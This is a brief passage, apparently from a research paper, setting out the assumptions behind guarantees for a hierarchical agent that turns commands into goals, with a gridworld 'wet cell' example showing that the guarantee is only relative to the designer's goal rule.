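These guarantees rest on demanding assumptions. Some worker policy must be able to reach every commanded goal with certainty in the time allowed. The results for preferences also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that people's choices follow a standard probability model, and that instructions can make people value reaching the goal enough. The agent also needs an accurate enough simulator.

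The designer supplies the rule that turns each command into a goal, and the guarantee is relative only to the best hierarchy that uses this rule. If every available goal lies beyond the wet cell, an agent that meets the guarantee will still get wet. Yan and Lipton show that, with cardinal feedback, the agent can also learn to choose among several such rules, but at least one of them has to include a dry goal.
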